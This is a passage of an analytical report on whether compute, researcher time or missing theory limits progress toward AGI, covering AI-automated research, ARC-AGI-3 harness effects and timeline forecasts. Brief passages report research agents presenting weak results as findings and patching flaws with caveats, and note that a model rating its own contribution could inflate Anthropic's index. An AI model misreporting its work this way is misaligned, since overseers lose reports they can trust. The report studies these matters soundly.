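It is hard to tell which account is right from only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending that year. A different constant ratio would not change either estimate of σ, but a ratio that varied over time could. The problem is worse for frontier experiments, because the assumption makes their number the same every year, when it should change with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

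The FLOP estimate is also uncertain. When they calculated the price of computation differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. That value implies a ceiling on output, but a high one: with equal weights, unlimited researchers could still raise output more than 300-fold.

Barnett's trend suggests that the truth may lie between the two accounts. Computation in published experiments grew about 2.5× a year, more slowly than in the largest training runs, where it grew about 5× a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, Barnett leaves out most tests at scale, which are the experiments most likely to keep pace with the largest runs.

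Better theory could also make computation less of a limit, because a laboratory that can predict large-scale results from small trials can get more useful experiments from the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's model includes this ability but treats it as constant. If researchers kept getting better at such predictions, computation would limit them less than the model implies.

### Is researcher time scarcer than computation?

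*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that the text of the internet is almost certainly enough to train an AI to superhuman level, even starting from algorithms that people designed. Its author also expects that researchers will always be able to make practical advances by improving algorithms. The author thinks more computation would help too, but only in the trivial sense that a chess program plays better if it runs for longer. One commenter, who otherwise accepted much of the post, called this extreme.

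Barnett's results give the view some support, since half of the innovations he studied needed no more hardware than a university department might own. Anthropic's experience also supports it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people can no longer review code as fast as the company's AI system, Claude, produces it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the whole project gets only twice as fast.

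Laboratories' budgets are some evidence that finding better ideas depends on computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. In standard economic theory, a company that spends its money as productively as possible spends on each input in proportion to how much a 1% increase in that input would add to output. If the other two thirds went to computation, 1% more computation would add about twice as much research output as 1% more researchers. This is only suggestive, because the estimate dates from 2024, it covers more than research, and companies may misjudge what helps them.

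Laboratories could test the question directly by randomly giving some teams more people and others more computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes this experiment but notes that it would be expensive. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

### AI systems as researchers

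If AI systems could do research, researchers' time would be much less scarce, but the systems would need the same chips as experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates its own research and development work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without people). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means AL4, at which Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached AL5, where the system would also identify the problem and decide what to do about it. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledges using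 its own models to do the rating. A model that overestimated its contribution would inflate the index, and nobody outside the company can check the records.

In its September 2026 post "Research acceleration", OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

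Measures of how much AI speeds up research vary with what they count. Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, reported working about four times as fast. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI.

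The company's overall judgement is probably the most informative of the three, since more code does not necessarily mean more knowledge. Surveys are particularly weak evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised the sample size and framing of the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

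### Engineering without discovery

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions whose answers were not yet public. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

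The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents' initial hypotheses were close to those of the human researchers, but they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats instead of designing a better study.

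Both agents also used less than half of their model budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They failed because they did not recognise that the problem was unsolved, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. One repeat with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the software around Opus 4.8 caused them. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

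Most evidence of AI doing research concerns execution, meaning work on tasks that someone else has defined and that a program can often score. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one benchmark to nearly all of them within fifteen months. Programs have also discovered better learning rules, but within a framework that people chose.

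There is also some evidence that AI systems have research judgement. In a comparison of research decisions at Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time. However, choosing a good next step in an existing project is much easier to test than deciding which question to ask or when to abandon an approach. None of these results shows an AI system producing a new theory of learning or intelligence.

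### Could the feedback loop sustain itself?

AI could still greatly speed up progress by doing only the execution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines when the feedback loop between better AI and better algorithms would keep accelerating without extra people or chips. In its calculation, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so laboratories must triple their effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The loop sustains itself if each gain in efficiency improves AI systems enough to supply the next increase in effort.

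The calculation measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. Research effort would rise by a similar factor only if each point increased it by about 15%.

The actual figure seems lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, because 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09.

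This is an average over the whole period, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. If all of the fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added 19%, which is above the threshold. But if research has become at most twice as fast, as Anthropic's August report implies, each of those eight points added at most 9%. The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that research effort tripled each year. If the recent surge in AI coding made effort grow faster without a matching rise in efficiency, the threshold is higher than 15%.

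As AI systems become better researchers, a shortage of experiment compute could weaken the loop because they would have more ideas than they could test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) examines how AI labour could replace human labour as systems become cheaper to run and able to do more research tasks. It explicitly leaves out shortages of experiment compute, so it doesn't show whether they would stop the acceleration.

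AI systems can quickly test a faster way to run the same calculation, but judging a new architecture takes much longer. Gains from faster code are limited, because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast. Progress may therefore come in spurts that end when the easily tested improvements run out.

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI researchers could plausibly keep improving benchmark results without finding the breakthroughs that would let systems learn efficiently in new environments. In the paper's account, a system optimising for benchmarks might also find such a breakthrough, for instance an algorithm that learns from little data and keeps learning after deployment. A laboratory would then need enough experiment compute to test whether the algorithm still worked at scale.

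## What theory is said to be missing, and how have those claims fared?

Many AI researchers believe that AGI needs something beyond larger versions of today's systems. AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI research, surveyed its community, and 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

Press accounts changed the wording. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* turned "unlikely" into a statement that scaling will not be sufficient. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* put language models in its headline, although the question covered all current approaches. Even with the original wording, researchers could have answered "unlikely" whether they think language models lack a single component or are a dead end.

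The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 36% answered those in AAAI's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If everyone answered the AGI question, the 76% represents 361 people, but if only 36% did, it represents about 130. The survey is also old for this field. Henry Kautz, a member of the panel behind the report, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers' perception of AI lags a year or two behind the technology.

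According to The Decoder, the panel found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, lacked a human-like memory for events, and were weak at causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. Other writers have made more specific claims about what is missing. We can judge these claims by whether machines later did what these writers said they would fail to do and, if so, whether scale or a new method made the difference.

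### Creating explanations

In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch made one of the most sweeping claims, that the field had made no progress towards AGI. In the version published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that no one was "any better at programming an AGI than Turing himself would have been". He still argued that AGI must be possible, because a universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical system, including a brain.

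Deutsch thought that programs cannot create new explanations. Programmers normally start by specifying what a program should produce. Nobody can do this for a new scientific theory, because anyone who could specify it would already have the theory. Deutsch therefore thought that AGI needed a breakthrough in philosophy that would explain how minds create and criticise explanations.

Deutsch also denied that minds get their theories by extrapolating from experience. He had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, yet he was not surprised when one began with 20, because he knew how calendars work. But extrapolation could also predict this change. A short program that counts upwards fits all the past years, and Solomonoff induction would give it more weight than a longer program that counts to 1999 and then does something else. His argument is stronger for theories about things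 nobody has observed, such as the curvature of spacetime.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, replied to Deutsch the same year. He thought the field did not need a philosophical breakthrough. He attributed the absence of AGI to computers that had been too weak until recently, little research funding, and the difficulty of integrating many components into one system in which they help one another.

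Computing power and funding for AI have since grown enormously, and AI has improved greatly, as Goertzel would have expected. He was less right about integration, because most of the improvement came from training large networks on huge amounts of data, not from combining many separately designed parts. But systems that combine a language model with memory and tools look somewhat more like what he had in mind.

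One commenter discussing *Creative blocks* online argued that creativity must be a kind of search, which gets faster with experience of similar problems. The commenter also claimed that the "no free lunch" theorem rules out any shortcut, but the theorem concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, and a suitable inductive bias is a shortcut on the problems that actually arise. Evolution also counts against the need for a philosophical breakthrough, since it produced minds that create explanations without any theory to guide it.

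Mathematics is now the best place to test Deutsch's claim. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. The conjecture is that in any network that cannot be split in two by cutting a single line, one can choose a set of loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them.

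OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, also claims that AI helped solve long-open problems. It reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems with known answers. Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, reported a score of 97.6% after correcting errors in the problems.

The benchmark score therefore has outside support, but it measures whether a model can find answers somebody already knows. The claims about open problems are more relevant to creativity, but they come from the company that built the models. Their value depends on whether other mathematicians can confirm the proofs. A program can also check a proof if somebody translates it into a formal language.

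If the proofs hold up, it is hard to argue that machines can't create knowledge. Deutsch could still reply that people had stated the conjecture, and that a proof has a specification, since it must follow from the axioms. Having a specification makes mathematics unusually suitable for reinforcement learning on reasoning, the method behind many recent gains. A language model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. There is no such program to check a theory about spacetime. The method was new, but it needed large pretrained models and a great deal of computation.

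Deutsch has since put more emphasis on how people choose their problems. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes human thinking as mainly choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, Altman had asked Deutsch what he would think if a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him, provided the model could also explain why it had picked that problem.

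It is useful to know what result would change Deutsch's mind, but working out quantum gravity is far too high a standard for AGI. No human has done it, and a system could do most cognitive work as well as a skilled person without doing it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of Deutsch's talks, *Knowledge creation and its risks*, includes the claim that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." Because quantum gravity is the only agreed test, almost nothing that happens before a system passes it could count against this claim.

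### Posing the problem

Herbert Roitblat makes a similar argument that is easier to test in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025). He argues that AI systems look intelligent because people do the difficult part of the work, and he calls this "anthropogenic debt". In his list, people choose the training data, the architecture, the training task, the measure of success, the problem and the prompt, among other things, while the machine only adjusts its parameters by gradient descent.

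Roitblat relies on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Chess is well structured because its rules fix the starting position, the legal moves and what counts as winning. Climate change is ill structured because people first have to decide whether to reduce emissions, remove carbon from the air or build flood barriers, and they may never know for certain whether they chose well. He thinks people usually simplify such a problem until a computer can solve what remains.

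Some problems become easy only when the solver represents them differently. Roitblat's example is a checkerboard of 32 black and 32 red squares, with two red squares removed from opposite corners. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62. A computer could try every arrangement, but would have to start again for a larger board. However, each domino covers one black square and one red one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each colour. The board has 32 black squares and 30 red ones, so the dominoes can't cover it, and the same argument works for boards of any size.

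Roitblat predicted that current models could repeat insights of this kind from the web but could not solve insight problems whose answers nobody knew. A confirmed proof of the cycle double cover conjecture would be strong evidence against this prediction, because people had failed for decades to find a representation that made the problem easy. His list of what humans and machines contribute also leaves out some of the machine's work. A network learns by gradient descent, but once trained, it can do work that nobody did for it, such as writing a program to solve a problem its designers had never seen.

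His complaint about who chooses the problems has held up better. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents received a research question, did all the engineering and then failed to see that their answers were inadequate. However, researchers could train a system to propose questions by rewarding it when the answers prove useful. This training could be slow and expensive, because usefulness may take years to become clear. A theory of what makes a question promising would give quicker feedback, and more computation would let a laboratory try more questions.

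### Adapting to something new

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks that most AI benchmarks measure the wrong thing. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already seen. Priors are the knowledge built into the system, and experience is what it has learned from. Suppose two systems reach the same level of skill on equally unfamiliar tasks, one with 10 units of priors and experience and the other with 1,000. By this measure, the first is 100 times as intelligent. Chollet defined these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

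His ARC benchmarks are a practical substitute. Each task in the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and the pursuit of a goal.

Language models grew enormously between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, but their score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% to about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 76%, or 88% with 172 times as much computation per task. A new method therefore produced most of the gain and also made additional computation useful, though it would have achieved little without a large model. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier models could not.

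ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind, and the leading models at first scored in the low single digits. ARC-AGI-3 came a year later and replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The games have no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The best model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed, so a system can finish a game and still lose points for taking unnecessary actions.

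In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one test and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It called the results meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim Astra is AGI.

### Why did one model get two scores?

The two tests used the same model and the same games but different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories so that they fit within the model's input limit.

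The amount of reasoning the model may do before each action affects the score much more in one harness than in the other:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra, using the adapter with no reasoning effort, still beat its best Standard score by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. In runs where both harnesses solved the game, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

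OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. People can solve every game in the benchmark, but a typical player often takes more actions than the baseline allows.

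Part of the apparent gap in adaptation was therefore a shortage of memory. That part closed without more training compute, since the model stayed the same, and without a new theory of intelligence. People can think about a game from one move to the next without writing everything down, so it seems unfair to deny a model the same ability. The adapter also contains no knowledge about the games. The 99.9% figure therefore seems better for judging what Astra can do.

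The Standard score is better for comparing models. TNW criticises widespread reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times as much. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games even in this harness, where it has to decide for itself what is worth remembering.

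It isn't possible to say how much of that eightfold rise came from scale. OpenAI credits Astra to years of research and major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a list that includes both computation and methods. Separating their effects would require training a model of Astra's size with Sol's methods and one of Sol's size with Astra's methods.

### Learning from little and remembering it

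Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who expects a new age of research, argued in late 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A second student practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well, but will probably have the better career because they have learned something more general. Sutskever expected existing methods to keep improving systems for a while without producing this kind of learning.

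In the same season, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, named continual learning as one of the missing pieces. A person who joins a company gradually learns how things work there, while a language model starts each conversation with the same parameters it had after training. He expected this and the other problems that keep AI agents from doing an employee's job to take about ten years to solve.

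Astra's results count against the broadest version of Sutskever's claim. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, out of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize tested. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in their use of actions, and it acknowledges that they did not. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt describes a step change in how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments.

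But Chollet's formula counts all of a system's experience, not only what it gains inside the game. For a language model, that includes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The formula also counts the priors a person inherits, which are hard to measure. Astra now learns quickly within one kind of game, but it probably still needed much more total experience than a person does to reach that point.

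The games also provide little evidence about continual learning. Astra kept its discoveries in notes and summaries, which last for one game. A suitable test would give a system months of varied work and measure whether it got better at new tasks without getting worse at old ones. Networks tend to fail at this because training on new examples overwrites what they learned from earlier ones.

Developers can already solve this with computation by mixing the new examples with the old data and training again, but doing this every day for every user would be prohibitively expensive. A method that updated a network cheaply and safely would make this retraining unnecessary. External notes are a cheaper substitute, and Astra's improvement from 62.7% to 99.9% suggests that better use of stored information can achieve more than many people expected. However, nobody has shown that notes can replace the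 judgement a person gradually develops over years in a job.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, takes the theory view much further. He thinks the human brain runs a fairly simple and general learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, and that language models will level off before AGI because they lack it. As evidence, he notes that people developed language, farming and science without any teacher or body of text to imitate.

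If Byrnes is right, theory is by far the main bottleneck. On Carlsmith's central estimate, an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain would need about a 500th of the computation used to train Grok 4. Many companies could therefore afford to train an AGI as soon as anyone published the algorithm.

The brain is good evidence that efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is simple, because children may learn quickly largely because of evolved inductive bias. Byrnes predicts that language models will level off, but this is hard to test because he doesn't expect it to happen at any particular score. Models haven't leveled off on the benchmarks described here, and their ability to complete longer and longer tasks counts at least somewhat against his view. However, none of these results shows a system developing a whole field of knowledge from nothing, as humanity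 did.

### Modelling the world

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave, which an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. He thinks that text contains too little of this knowledge and that machines should learn it from video and other sensory data. His proposed systems would predict a simplified description of what will happen next rather than every pixel.

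In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. This prediction failed, as language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. The failure shows that even an expert can badly misjudge what a larger model will learn from text, though it doesn't show that text contains everything.

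LeCun's mathematical argument concerns accumulating errors. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake with probability e each time it produces a token. The chance that an answer of n tokens contains no such mistake is

(1 − e)^n.

With e at 0.1%, this is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can never correct them. But models trained to reason often notice an error and go back, and they now complete tasks that require far more than 10,000 tokens.

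Astra also provides direct evidence of world models. It kept notes, in a compact notation of its own, on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. In another test, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and compared its predictions with what it observed.

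This result also bears on the AAAI survey, in which 61.8% of those who answered a question about human-level reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for it would have to be symbolic. Symbolic methods work with explicit statements and rules, as early AI programs did. Astra used explicit rules, but a neural network wrote them, and no researcher had to design a symbolic system for these games. Human-level reasoning may therefore need symbols, as these respondents thought, but they may have been wrong to expect that researchers would have to supply them.

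ARC-AGI-3 is much simpler than the world LeCun has in mind. Its games take place on a grid, where the same action always has the same effect and nothing changes until the player moves. A robot in a kitchen has to deal with liquids, soft objects, blurred images and people who walk in front of it. The AAAI report's chapter on robotics argues that an agent cannot learn how to act from reading or watching video, though it adds that an agent does not strictly need a body to learn cause and effect. LeCun's claim is therefore still open for the physical world, and it matters for AGI only to the extent that cognitive work depends on physical understanding. Landgrebe and Smith go further and deny that any machine could model such a world well enough.

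### Do sceptics keep moving the test?

Supporters of the present approach complain that whenever a machine passes a test, sceptics say the test never measured intelligence. Chess is the classic case. Roitblat recalls Douglas Hofstadter arguing in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence, but the programs that eventually won did it by searching a tree of moves. ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice as models caught up.

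The charge is mostly unfair to ARC Prize, which said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. A test can also be informative without being conclusive, since a system that can't learn a simple game is clearly not generally intelligent, while one that can may still lack a great deal. But if failing a test is evidence against general intelligence, passing it must be at least some evidence for it. Sceptics who cited models' low ARC scores should therefore be less confident now than they were in early 2026.

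Roitblat argues that passing a test is no evidence of how the system passed it. He says that inferring general intelligence from a correct answer commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding from missing cookies that a particular person took them. He is right that a score can't prove which method a system used, but it can change the odds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system uses a general method, and that such a method would pass the test 90% of the time. If a narrow trick would pass 5% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the method is general to 67%. If the trick would pass 80% of the time, a pass raises it only to 11%. A benchmark's value therefore depends on how hard it is to pass without a general method.

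Contamination is one of those other means. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data, and a model may recall an answer it appears to work out. Roitblat also suggests that people could label the possible ARC patterns in advance, so that a model merely reproduced their reasoning. A 30-by-30 grid in ten colours allows 10^900 patterns, so the labellers would have to guess which few a puzzle designer would choose. This is conceivable for ARC-AGI-1 but much less plausible for ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the rules by acting and Astra's reported scores come from games outside the public set.

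A company could still build thousands of similar games and train on them. The test would then contain new games of a familiar type, and success would be weaker evidence that a model can adapt to unfamiliar kinds of task. The best safeguard is to give models tasks that nobody designed as a benchmark, such as open problems in mathematics.

The charge of heavy tooling depends on what the tools contribute. Roitblat describes a 2024 study that compared physicians using a language model with the model on its own. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model's solo attempt, so they contributed to its success. He also describes a system for Bongard problems, which ask what six drawings share that six others lack. Its developer had done some of the thinking for it by reducing this open question to a choice between two pictures.

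Astra's memory features did not solve any game for it. When Astra could run code, it wrote the solvers itself. ARC Prize warns, however, that its human testers had no such tools and that the result reflects the model and its tools together. Under this report's definition of AGI, an ability should count whether it is in the network or in the surrounding software, as long as people don't have to rebuild that software for each new task.

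People still chose the games and decided what counted as winning. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world, and is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation. Such a test would come much closer to measuring what Deutsch and Roitblat say machines cannot do.

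## How do forecasts of AGI depend on which constraint is binding?

Forecasts based on computation and forecasts based on a missing idea give different dates for AGI, and they differ in how much a shortage of chips or money would change those dates.

### From FLOP to a year

Suppose that training an AGI takes R FLOP with the methods of some starting year, that the largest training run of that year uses C FLOP, and that effective compute multiplies by g every year. The supply reaches the requirement after

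t = log(R/C) / log g

years. The growth rate g is the product of growth in spending, growth in the FLOP a dollar buys, and algorithmic progress.

Cotra's 2020 forecast works this way, except that growth slows over time. According to Epoch AI's explainer, the forecast assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. It also assumes that spending on the largest run doubles every two years from 2025 until it reaches 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, and that better methods halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a ceiling that depends on the anchor. The model starts with a $1 billion run in 2025 that gets 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total, which is close to the later estimate for Grok 4.

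A rough version of the calculation for 2050 goes as follows:

1. Spending has reached its limit, which is about $500 billion if the largest economy then produces $50 trillion a year.
2. The price has halved ten times since 2025, so a dollar buys 4 × 10^20 FLOP and the largest run uses 2 × 10^32.
3. If methods have halved the requirement every three years since 2020, each FLOP is worth about 1,000 of 2020's. The run is then equivalent to 2 × 10^35 FLOP in 2020 terms.

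Cotra's combined estimate had a median near 10^35 FLOP, so roughly half of the possible requirements are within reach by 2050. The full model gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The probability stays well below 100% because Cotra put a fifth of the weight on the evolution anchor and the possibility that every anchor was too low.

These dates are for transformative AI, not AGI. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined it as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. A system could do most cognitive work as well as a skilled person for some time before the economy grew that fast.

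### Why the date moved

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast with what happened. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×. Covering the twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP and 10^35 takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one, so the lines would cross in about 2042 or 2032. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because growth slows in the model after 2025.)

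Cotra's computation-based forecast went wrong mainly by underestimating algorithmic progress, which she had put at roughly 30% a year and which turned out to be about 200%. She said she had spent the least time on this part of the forecast. Correcting only that figure raises total growth from 3.6× to 8.3× a year and moves the crossing to 2033. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, had pointed out that the model used a single number for each such rate. If it had allowed for a wide range of growth rates, it would have assigned early dates a higher probability than the 10% or less it gave them.

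In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). A commenter added that her probability by 2030 had risen to about 15%. Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most of machine learning research, because the resulting systems would soon produce the rest. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does. She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Because her model assumed growth of about 2.5× a year after 2025, that correction moved the forecast only about two and a half years earlier.

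In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI speeds up its own research. As systems improve, they do more of the work of finding better methods and designing better chips, so the growth rate of available effective compute rises. This moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. The effect is limited because AI can't speed up research until it is capable enough to help. Suppose effective compute grows 3.6× a year for the first eight of the twelve orders of magnitude, and AI then doubles the pace. The last four take 3.6 years instead of 7.2, so all twelve take 18 years instead of 22.

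When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the median moved to 2030, a larger change than the feedback loop had made. But Davidson's model, like Cotra's, assumes that enough effective compute will produce the system, and better data on growth can't test that assumption.

### Does the required amount exist?

The strongest objection to this method came from Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with several generations of forecasters. He argues that the date depends on three things: the available computing power C, the state of knowledge K, and a function R(K) that gives the computation needed at each level of knowledge. AGI arrives in the first year t when

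C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Forecasters can plot C, but they can't measure K and know almost nothing about R. In his view, they therefore can't date the arrival of AGI from a graph of C, however precise. His example is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI did not follow.

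Yudkowsky also compares computation with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He expects them to use computation just as differently. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cotra, whose neural-network anchors take the number of training examples from measurements of real networks. It is a better criticism of using the brain to decide how large the network should be.

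Cotra's model allowed for better methods, but Yudkowsky doubted that they improve at one smooth rate. If methods halve the required computation every two to three years, he argued, someone using only 2017 techniques should be able to match GPT-2 with about twice its computation, and someone using only 2006 techniques should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. He thought both implausible. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to train networks more than a few layers deep. The winning entry in a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because nobody had a standard way to turn more computation into one better model.

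Later evidence supports him on the first example. Even in the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, LSTMs needed 8 to 29 times as much computation as transformers. A computation-based forecast can still include a finite multiple like this. The Go example is a bigger problem for such forecasts, because no multiple can make up for a method that stops improving with size.

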